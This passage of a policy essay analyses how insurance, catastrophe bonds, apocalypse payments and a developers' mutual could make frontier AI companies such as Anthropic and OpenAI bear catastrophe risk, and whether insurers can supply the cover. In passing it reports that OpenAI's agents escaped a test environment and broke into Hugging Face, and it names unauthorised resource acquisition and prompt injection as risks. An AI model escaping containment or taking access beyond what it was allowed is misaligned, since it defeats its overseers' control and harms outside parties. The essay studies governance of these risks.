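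The $200 billion cap is also out of date by Trout's own standard. According to the paper, the cap should be well above what the developer could pay, because a solvent company with a low cap would escape damages it could afford. Trout's 2025 article put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, well below the cap. Anthropic now has about $264 billion in liquidity alone. A $200 billion cap would therefore excuse it from damages it could pay in full, and could leave it with less reason to be careful than ordinary liability would. Meeting Trout's standard would now take a much higher cap, and insurers already struggle to cover far smaller amounts.

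### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes Reti and Weil's plan to get the missing cover from outside the insurance industry. They propose AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on the bonds that reinsurers use to pass hurricane and earthquake losses on to investors.

The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond. Investors such as hedge funds buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which serves as the premium. If a defined disaster happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money. Because the money is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on whether an insurer survives the disaster.

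The bond needs a precise trigger. It could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but may leave victims waiting for years. It could pay sooner if the trigger were a measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, but this trigger may miss a real catastrophe or be set off by a harmless incident. A trigger based on AI losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but it makes careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

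The coupon would have a base rate plus a surcharge, which would be lower for developers with better scores on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent measure of their safety practices. Nobody has built the index yet, but Reti and Weil think it could draw on the work of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of the collateral a year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking on an unfamiliar risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14% of the collateral. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

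These bonds are expensive per dollar of cover, but their cost is tiny relative to a frontier developer's revenue. Anthropic earns $10 million in about 80 minutes. Even with $5 billion of collateral and a 14% coupon, five developers sharing the cost equally would each pay $140 million a year, or 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue. The $10 million figure is also derived from what developers might be willing to pay given their existing safety budgets, so it isn't evidence that a premium based on the actual danger would be large. The bonds could establish a public price for AI risk, which might be useful to other insurers, but the sceptics' objection still applies at the sizes Reti and Weil describe.

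### Paying people before the disaster

No insurance policy can compensate anyone after human extinction, so an insurer could sell extinction cover for almost nothing, knowing it would never have to pay a claim. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI safety researcher Soares (2023) therefore proposes that developers pay "apocalypse insurance" in advance to every person whose life they put at risk.

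Soares treats the payment as a trade in which people accept a risk in return for money. If a company wants to do something that might kill you, there is presumably some sum for which you would accept the risk, and if the company can't afford that sum, it should not go ahead. Airlines, for example, could in principle pay a very small amount to the people they fly over, who face a very small risk. The price of risking everyone's life would be far higher. Soares would set each developer's premium at its chance of destroying the world multiplied by the value of humanity's entire future, and expects that to make reckless development unaffordable.

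A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* estimates that the industry would owe roughly $100 billion a year, assuming a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valuing the world at twenty years of global output, and spreading the cost over 77 years. That is about 85% of the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Soares says that 93% of people working on the problem put the chance of AI destroying much of the future's value at 10% or more. Using a 10% risk in the same calculation raises the bill to about $2.6 trillion a year.

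The charge is certainly large enough to affect developers, but its size depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Another commenter points out that some people would refuse any sum for a serious risk of death, so the trade could never include everyone. A third objects that officials could abuse the power to fine companies for harm that has not happened. Like the oil tax, the charge would also reduce activity without improving care, unless the estimated probability fell when a developer became more careful. Soares replies that the post was about a principle and did not set out a workable policy. In practice, Soares supports an international shutdown of AI development enforced by governments.

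### Can the developers pay for their own disasters?

Much of the case for compulsory cover depends on developers being judgment-proof. Soares's hypothetical company destroys the world and Weil's "insurable layer" stops far short of that, but a rich company might be able to pay for a wide range of disasters in between. In a 2025 article, Trout tests the premise with a liability of $20 billion, which Trout estimates is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

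Trout finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout, who argued the opposite in 2024, was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main problem insurance could solve in this industry. Short-sightedness, overconfidence and the race for customers seem more important.

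That conclusion is now stronger for Anthropic. The article used annual revenue of about $2 billion, which the company now earns in 11 days. A $20 billion liability would take less than 8% of its $264 billion. OpenAI is harder to judge because it is losing money and would depend on investors to rescue it.

Insurance adds most where damages exceed what the developer could pay. According to Trout, Weil would prefer a policy that pays only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. That limits moral hazard, because the developer still loses everything first, but it also lowers the premium, because such losses are rarer. If there is a 0.2% yearly chance of damages exhausting both Anthropic's assets and a further $20 billion of cover, expected claims on that cover are $40 million a year. With claims at 40% of the price, the premium is $100 million, or 0.15% of revenue. Even $200 billion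 of such cover would cost only $1 billion if the chance of exhausting it were the same. The policies with the biggest premiums in the table would mostly charge Anthropic for losses it could have paid itself.

Supporters of compulsory cover can reply that a company cannot pay victims with its market value. Anthropic already needs much of its $264 billion for computing, and it would struggle to raise more after a disaster. If it went bankrupt, victims would compete with suppliers with claims under its $895.4 billion of spending commitments. Trout adds that AI developers' most valuable assets are often software and skilled staff. Software can be hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

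This argument is convincing about compensation but weaker about deterrence. Suppose a disaster causes $600 billion of harm and Anthropic goes bankrupt with $200 billion left for its victims. The victims are $400 billion short, but the shareholders could lose the company's whole $1.5 trillion value, more than twice the harm. Trout similarly argues that the standard model counts a firm's present assets and ignores the future profits it would forfeit in bankruptcy. The incentive does fail to limit the size of a disaster. Once the damage is enough to ruin the company, its owners lose nothing more if the damage doubles, so they have no financial reason to pay for an emergency plan that would reduce the damage but not save the company.

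Managers' short horizons are a better reason to want a large premium. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, an executive who stays for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before it happens, but a $10 billion premium would be due this year however far ahead the executive looks. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of shareholder votes through a single special share. They therefore have less to fear from impatient investors and may look further ahead. But Trout expects AI start-ups to worry more about falling behind a rival than about a remote lawsuit.

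Trout doubts that money on this scale would matter even then. In the 2025 article, Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company was then xAI, would not behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. But a company still owns its cash reserve and earns interest on it, whereas it does not get a premium back. At a 5% rate on line, $80 billion of cover would cost $4 billion every year.

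## The view that the conditions of cover matter more than its price

Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, as Weil points out, so a driver whom no insurer will accept can't legally drive. Being unable to drive is usually a far greater loss than the premium. Some supporters of insurance for frontier developers hope it will work the same way. If Anthropic needed a policy, the insurer could influence the company by attaching conditions to it, even if the premium were only $15 million a year.

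A small change to the decision rule shows how. Suppose an insurer will cover only developers that adopt a certain safety measure. By adopting it, a developer then gains the whole value of being insured, V, instead of a discount, ΔP:

C < V + ΔR + B

V is everything the developer would lose by having no cover, minus the premium it would save. If customers who supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue left because it had no insurance, the company would lose $6.8 billion a year in sales and, at its adjusted operating margin of 15%, about $1 billion in profit. V would then be more than 300 times the $3 million safety discount in the base case.

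### What an insurer can do besides charge more

An insurer's bluntest option is to refuse cover, which gives a developer a reason to be careful only if insurers accept careful developers and turn away careless ones. Many insurers are now pulling back from AI in general, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help build a robust market. If a developer can't get cover however safe its models are, insurance gives it no reason to make them safer. A refusal also achieves little if a competing insurer will accept the same developer on easier terms.

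Insurers can also exclude AI from the ordinary policies of businesses that use it, which could leave those businesses to pay for its errors themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests stronger safety standards as a remedy. The businesses might demand safer models, or ask developers to promise to cover their losses.

An insurer can require customers to meet certain standards before cover starts. Cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout imagines AI insurers requiring protection against prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or document hijacks an AI system. Such requirements suit a poorly understood risk because the insurer does not have to estimate how much a measure reduces expected claims, as it would to set a fair discount. It only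 has to judge that the measure is worth having and check that it is in place. However, insurers may prefer measures that are easy to check over those that matter most.

Inspection continues after the policy begins. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers once relied on long yearly questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. Trout expects AI insurers to use red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and points out that this is much cheaper for an AI model than for a nuclear plant. Insurers also told Trout that they give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. A $300 million policy could therefore bring serious scrutiny even if its premium is trivial to the buyer. But the insurer would need access to the developer's internal work, because testing released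 products would have revealed nothing about the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

If a developer breaks the conditions, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim. With $300 million of cover, the developer could lose up to 100 times the $3 million discount, although Anthropic could easily absorb the loss. The threat also depends on someone making a claim. A sceptical commentary on LawAI's website gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part. Strict conditions can also encourage secrecy. Trout reports that in some cyber cases, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

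Insurers can pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. A developer bears the full cost of its own research while its rivals copy the results, but an insurer that covers the whole industry gains from every accident the research prevents. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it still rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Competing insurers can also copy each other's research, so this works best when one insurer covers every developer or when insurers share the cost, as they do with the institute. Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because that research wouldn't make the products they already cover any safer.

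Insurers can also lobby for stricter laws, as car insurers did for compulsory airbags. Such laws bind even companies that never buy a policy. Critics worry that insurers would lobby for limits on liability instead, since those also reduce claims. Trout replies that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. If insurers had little influence then, their support for stricter AI laws might also have little effect.

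### Who demands insurance from frontier developers

Most of these methods depend on the developer needing a policy. Large business customers create some of that need. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies "practically a prerequisite" for selling to them. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, add that smaller AI companies buy insurance to win such contracts and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to be covered.

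The largest companies can promise to cover customers' losses themselves instead of buying insurance. In 2023 Microsoft offered to cover copyright claims against customers over their use of its AI tools, and within months OpenAI and Adobe had made similar offers. A customer may well accept a guarantee from a company with $264 billion of liquidity in place of an insurance policy.

The policies that customers want also leave out most catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. An insurer selling such a policy would mainly care about ordinary accidents. Some of the policy's conditions could still help with larger dangers, because controls that protect customers' data can also make a model harder to steal.

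Lenders can be more demanding. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers restricted terrorism cover, and large construction projects stalled because banks often required that cover for a loan. Banks that finance AI data centres have a similar reason to want cover for fire and storms, which could destroy their collateral. But Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, are transforming the market for physical risks, so they may provide much of this cover. Lenders have less reason to ask for cover against harm a model causes to third parties, unless the damages could bankrupt the borrower.

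Investors have shown little sign of insisting on catastrophe cover. They paid $91.6 billion for Anthropic's shares despite its warning about gaps in its insurance. The law does not require catastrophe cover either. Compulsory cover has only been proposed, and the FRONTIER Act would require auditors, not insurance. V is therefore close to zero today for catastrophe cover, and a frontier developer that an insurer turns away can continue operating without it.

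### Trout's narrow mandate

In a December 2025 article, Trout proposes making catastrophe cover compulsory for a few companies. Trout thinks a broader mandate would achieve little.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many AI developers and businesses that deploy their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
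| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or similar threats |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for a new market by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims arrive. This works for frequent, minor accidents, which soon produce data, but it is a poor way to learn about disasters. Because the cover would be spread over thousands of customers, no insurer could afford to examine each one closely. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Where the law required them to cover catastrophes, they would treat them as a small part of a general policy, and an industry insider told Trout that insurers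 might at best set up a working group on the subject.

The broad mandate would also focus on accidents that developers already have good reasons to prevent. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up and can switch to a competitor, but they are much less able to judge whether a developer could prevent a disaster that has never happened.

An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few companies would have to work out how a disaster might happen and which precautions would prevent it, rather than wait for claims. Trout would require the insurer to have a financial rating of about A or better, partly so that it could resist pressure from the AI industry to charge too little. The law could also require the insurer to search systematically for threats that nobody has yet considered.

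The premium would still be small by the sceptics' standard. If the rate were 6% to 10%, as Trout expects for smaller limits, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, equal to 16 to 26 hours of Anthropic's sales. Trout's plan would therefore have to influence Anthropic mainly through the insurer's conditions, which would be hard to ignore because the law would require the policy.

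The ban on captives is essential to this plan, because without it the biggest developers would insure themselves. Trout adds that smaller developers would then struggle to find cover. The ban would need careful drafting to prevent fronting, in which a developer pays an approved insurer to issue the policy and the insurer passes nearly all the risk to the developer's own captive.

Trout doubts that insurers would willingly offer one developer much more than $500 million of this cover. The government could force them to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers back each policy. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, with the threat of a compulsory pool used to persuade them. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members.

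### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, develop the idea of a mutual for frontier developers. With its members' money at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. In Trout's earlier account, each member would pay a premium based on its risk and level of activity. Members would elect the board, so no single developer could control the mutual as a parent company controls its captive insurer.

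Kvist, Dattani and Trout have a commercial interest in the subject. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. It sells insurance for AI systems and audits them against its own standard, AIUC-1. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems passing the audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Trout replies that the research behind the December article came before the job. That defence does not cover the September proposal, which all three wrote while connected to the company. They also argue that insurers' interests are aligned with safety because insurers profit by measuring and managing risk accurately. But a company that sells audits also profits when more customers need audits, whether or not the audits prevent accidents.

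The idea has support outside the company. Oxford Law Blogs suggests that developers might form mutuals if the law made them share liability for one another's disasters, and notes that many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals even though they compete for clients.

Lawsuits are slow, and most settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Peer review would let specialists from other developers investigate instead, and few outsiders would know as well what to look for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, engineers from Anthropic and Google could have studied how the agents escaped, and a mutual insurer could have required every member to make the necessary fixes as a condition of cover. But the reviewers would work for competitors that would want to see OpenAI's internal systems, and a frank report could help anyone who later sued the company.

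Cooperation between rivals might also break antitrust law. According to Trout, the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of that law, but not if they organise a boycott. The mutual would therefore need good safety reasons to refuse a developer cover. The developers seem willing to cooperate to some extent. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

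### What members could owe for a rival's disaster

A mutual can collect premiums in advance and, if its rules allow, charge members an extra assessment when claims exceed its funds. This assessment can be much larger than the premium.

Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer. Each has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that costs $20 billion, which the mutual covers in full. Each pays an annual premium of $200 million, equal to its expected claims, and gets it back after a year without a disaster. For simplicity, the mutual has no expenses or earlier reserves, and at most one disaster happens in a year.

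When a disaster happens, the mutual has $1 billion in premiums and owes $20 billion. It splits the remaining $19 billion equally among its five members, so each owes an assessment of $3.8 billion, or 19 times its premium. The assessment equals about 20 days of Anthropic's sales.

| | Developer with ample assets and no insurance | Member of the mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of having to pay | 1% | About 5% |
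| Payment after a disaster | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Average yearly cost | $200 million | $200 million |
| Chance of paying within five years | 5% | 22% |
| Yearly saving from halving its own risk | $100 million | $20 million |
| Yearly saving if all five halve their risks | $100 million | $100 million |

The average cost is the same, but $160 million of a member's $200 million now comes from disasters that its rivals cause. Anthropic would have a direct financial reason to care whether OpenAI secured its test environments. The payments would also be smaller and more frequent, so executives who expect to leave within a few years would have less reason to ignore them.

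A serious disadvantage of sharing the cost is that each member pays only a fifth of the damage it causes. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and halves a developer's risk. An uninsured developer would adopt it to save $100 million. A member of the mutual would save only $20 million, so it would not adopt the measure by itself. But if all five adopted it, each would save $100 million, so every member should vote to make it compulsory. A mutual that shared losses equally without enforcing standards would make its members less careful. It could restore some of the individual incentive by charging riskier members more, if it could identify them.

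The assessment, like the premium, depends on the limit. If the limit were Trout's minimum of $2 billion per developer, every dollar figure for the disaster and its cost would be a tenth as large, and each member's assessment would be $380 million, or about two days of Anthropic's sales.

Members might also struggle to pay an assessment when it came due. An assessment of $3.8 billion is about a third of the $11 billion that OpenAI reportedly raised in November, and a disaster at one developer could scare investors away from all of them. The threat of an assessment would not necessarily change behaviour beforehand, either. Trout notes that American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of major accidents since 1975, but formed a mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they began paying premiums in advance.

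### Would the members be strict with themselves?

Weil's objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay may not apply to a mutual. Its members would write their own rules, but unlike those auditors, they would have to pay for one another's accidents. A common rule would also remove one excuse for neglecting safety, because a developer that followed it would not fall behind the other members.

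Even so, members would support only rules that saved them money. In the five-member example, they would reject a measure that cost each of them $150 million a year, because it would save each only $100 million. They would do so even if the disaster caused $100 billion of harm and courts awarded victims only $20 billion, in which case the measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm per developer each year.

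Trout identifies another reason for weak standards. Under the negligence rule, courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. If a single insurer covered the whole industry, better safety research could raise that standard and make the insurer's customers liable for more accidents. The insurer would want careless customers to catch up with the others but might not want the best ones to improve. Strict liability would remove this problem, which is partly why Trout favours it.

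A voluntary mutual might also fail to attract the developers that need it most. A founder who thinks disaster is nearly impossible will see little reason to join, especially if it means paying for competitors' mistakes and letting their engineers investigate mistakes at the founder's company. The legal duty to buy cover could solve this, but only if developers couldn't buy it from a less demanding insurer.

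If the developers would not form a mutual, or let it become lax, Trout would fall back on the compulsory pool run by insurers. Insurers have no models of their own to release, so they should be less tempted to write lenient rules. But they would know less about the technology, and Trout expects them to charge more and have a more hostile relationship with the developers they inspect.

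## How much cover insurers and investors could supply

Premiums of several billion dollars a year are possible only if somebody can promise to pay $100 billion or more after a disaster. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic warned its investors that perhaps nobody can. According to EconoTimes, the warning applies to the insurance industry as a whole as well as to any single insurer.

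Companies list almost every conceivable danger in this part of a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk, so the passage is weak evidence of what insurers would sell. Even so, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* that the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called it "a signal". Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* treats it as a message to insurers who are still trying to understand the technology.

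Aon, the broker that worked on OpenAI's cover, provides better evidence. According to Allen, Aon's Kevin Kalinich said in 2025 that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. Brokers earn money by arranging insurance, so Aon had little reason to understate how much was for sale.

### How the market compares with the proposals

Reinsurers have more capital than ever. Aon estimates the total at $800 billion in mid-2026, according to *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Gallagher Re, another broker, uses a narrower measure and estimates $648 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (ProgramBusiness, 2026).

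Aon's total includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which outside investors supply through catastrophe bonds and similar arrangements. That capital grew by 18% in 2025, according to Artemis' *Alternative / ILS reinsurance capital grew 18% to $136bn in 2025*. Catastrophe bonds probably make up less than half of it, so $144.5 billion is a loose upper bound on the size of that market.

A single company can buy far less. Allen reports that a very large American company can get several billion dollars of cover for its property or cargo, while a frontier developer seems to reach its limit at a few hundred million. Limits for cyber and general liability policies are probably between the two, but brokers arrange the biggest programmes privately, so the table assumes a ceiling of $1 billion. It also includes Trout's much higher estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for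 any one company.

| What is available | Size | Compared with $10 billion of cover | Compared with $100 billion | Compared with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported AI cover, 2025 | up to $0.3 billion | 33 times as much | 333 times | 667 times |
| One company's cyber or liability cover (assumed) | $1 billion | 10 times as much | 100 times | 200 times |
| Most for one company (Trout) | $20 billion | 50% of it | 5 times | 10 times |
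| Alternative capital, including catastrophe bonds | $144.5 billion | 7% of it | 69% | 138% |
| Global reinsurance capital | $800 billion | 1.3% of it | 12.5% | 25% |

The last row makes large policies look easier to supply than they are. Reinsurers' capital already backs their promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and many other losses. The table is also for a single developer. If five developers each had to buy $100 billion of cover, insurers would be promising to pay up to $500 billion, equal to 63% of all reinsurance capital.

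Insurers have retreated after losses much smaller than a full payment on a $200 billion policy. They retreated from terrorism cover in 2001 after losses of $32.5 billion, according to Trout. Reinsurance capital fell by $100 billion, or 15%, in 2022, the largest fall in Aon's figures since 2016, which are reproduced by the association of American state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2026). A full payment on the $200 billion policy would cost the industry twice that amount.

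The insurance industry could find $10 billion of cover for an AI developer if it wanted to. Florida's property insurers bought an extra $5 billion to $7 billion of reinsurance in mid-2026, and the market absorbed it easily. Prices for American property catastrophe cover even fell by 15% to 25%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026). But the industry would struggle to supply $100 billion or more per developer, even if it were willing.

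### Why insurers hold back

An insurer can safely promise much more money than it holds, as long as its customers' losses are independent. Suppose it sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% yearly chance of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If it held $200 million, it could pay every claim in about 998 years out of 1,000.

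Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that the only danger is a 1% chance of the model failing everywhere at once. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion if the model fails, so it needs 50 times as much money to back the same policies. Kalinich said that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars.

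Insuring a developer as well as its customers increases the losses an insurer could face from a single failure. An insurer that sold Anthropic $10 billion of cover might also insure thousands of businesses that use Claude, and one failure could lead to claims on all of those policies.

Insurers also have little evidence on which to base a price. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable and had serious problems with five more. Two of the failures were that nobody can say how large the biggest loss might be, and that customers know much more about their AI systems than insurers do. Allen describes the third as the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another, but insurers lack good data on both. Known AI losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a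 mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Trout thinks people make too much of the missing data, because every new risk starts without a record. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That turned out to be roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout worries more about how fast AI changes, since a developer may replace a model just as an insurer finishes studying it. In June 2026 Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate frontier models and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk", because developers had restricted access to some models and public tests had become too easy.

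Many insurers don't know how much AI risk they have already accepted. Policies written before generative AI became common often neither include nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. S&P Global reports that traditional insurers are growing more concerned as they pay such claims.

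Silent cover also leads to disputes, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Clear exclusions can cause them too. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An insurer that doesn't know what it already owes has good reason to hold capital in reserve instead of using it to sell more AI cover.

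### What insurers have withdrawn and what they now sell

American insurers can now exclude AI from their policies much more easily. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for them, introduced templates for excluding generative AI, and the exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have since applied to use AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests.

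AI exclusions can be very broad. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* describes a proposal by the insurer W. R. Berkley to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI is a minor part of a product. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its own exclusions but wanted the option. Mosaic, which sells cover for software that includes AI, refuses to insure large language models because it considers them "a black box". The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

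A Geneva Association table, adapted from Aon's work, shows whether eight common types of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, insurers cover 13, partly cover 9 and exclude 90. The 90 exclusions probably overstate the gap, because many are losses that the type of policy isn't meant to cover, such as a stolen patent under a policy for employment disputes. Exclusions can also be difficult to enforce. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that an insurer may struggle to prove that an attacker used AI to write malware.

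Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, and they could make it easier for developers to find cover. An insurer that removes AI from 10,000 ordinary policies would lose less if a model failed, so it could sell more cover to the model's developer. But so far the new AI policies are small and mostly serve customers other than developers. In January 2026 Testudo launched cover for businesses sued over their use of generative AI, and in June the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its product lines. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

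The specialist policies cover up to $25 million at the insurer Armilla and up to $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Anthropic earns $50 million in about six and a half hours. It would need 200 policies of that size to get $10 billion of cover, and a single disaster could trigger claims on all of them.

### Two proposals for increasing the supply

In a paper published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in September 2026, Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in America. They now regulate it mainly by refusing to cover it. Allen thinks the root cause of these refusals is that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and warns that the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature and that cyber insurers never solved the same problem.

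Allen proposes four remedies, the cheapest of which is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report minor incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots already report near misses, while the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Second, state and federal officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Third, licensed private organisations would check AI systems against common standards. Fourth, the federal government would prepare to pay for catastrophes too large for private insurers.

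These measures could well help an ordinary business to insure its chatbot, which is Allen's main concern. They would help less with a $100 billion policy, because insurers can learn little about the chance of a disaster that has never happened from thousands of reports about wrong invoices. They might learn more from reports of AI agents escaping from test environments.

The proposal for licensed checkers also faces Weil's objection that developers would choose and pay their own checkers. Allen replies that a public authority would license the checkers, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk. The second reply is stronger, because a licensed checker may still want the developer to hire it again. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these checkers, sponsored Allen's research.

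The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI were exaggerated or unwarranted. They reasoned that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. The growth of small AI policies supports their view. But cyber insurance is weak evidence that anyone will sell $100 billion of AI cover, because cyber insurance limits remain far below that.

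Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the US government to run an exercise for AI catastrophes like the one in its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion, or 30% of today's global reinsurance capital.

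An AI version of the exercise might use a scenario in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or one in which it shuts down hospitals' computers. AI disasters could be harder to contain than a terrorist attack, and one could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues accept this but argue that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a pandemic or a cyberattack, whether or not AI caused it. The exercise would also be cheap, since running the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

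An estimate of how much a disaster could cost would help an insurer decide how much cover it can safely sell. To set the premium, the insurer also needs to know how likely the disaster is, and an exercise that assumes the disaster happens cannot measure that. Many safety measures make accidents less likely, so insurers could raise their limits after the exercise and still not know how large a discount a safer developer deserves. The scenarios could still suggest useful precautions, which Carpenter and colleagues consider a benefit even if the cost estimates are poor.

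### Would developers want the cover?

*Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 1993) describes how the oil company British Petroleum chose to insure most losses below $10 million and pay for larger ones itself. This is the opposite of the usual advice, which is to pay for small losses yourself and insure against the ones that could ruin you.

Many insurers competed to cover BP's small losses, and they could handle routine claims more cheaply than BP could. Few insurers offered cover for larger losses, and those that did charged high prices compared with expected claims and were more likely to dispute a claim. BP understood the risks of its oil platforms and refineries at least as well as insurers did. It could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars, and its shareholders could spread their own risk by investing in other companies.

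Much of this applies to frontier developers. They know more about their models than insurers do, and few insurers will sell them large policies. Their contracts also reduce what they need to insure. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit most business customers' claims to what they paid in the previous twelve months, although the company accepts wider responsibility for intellectual property claims.

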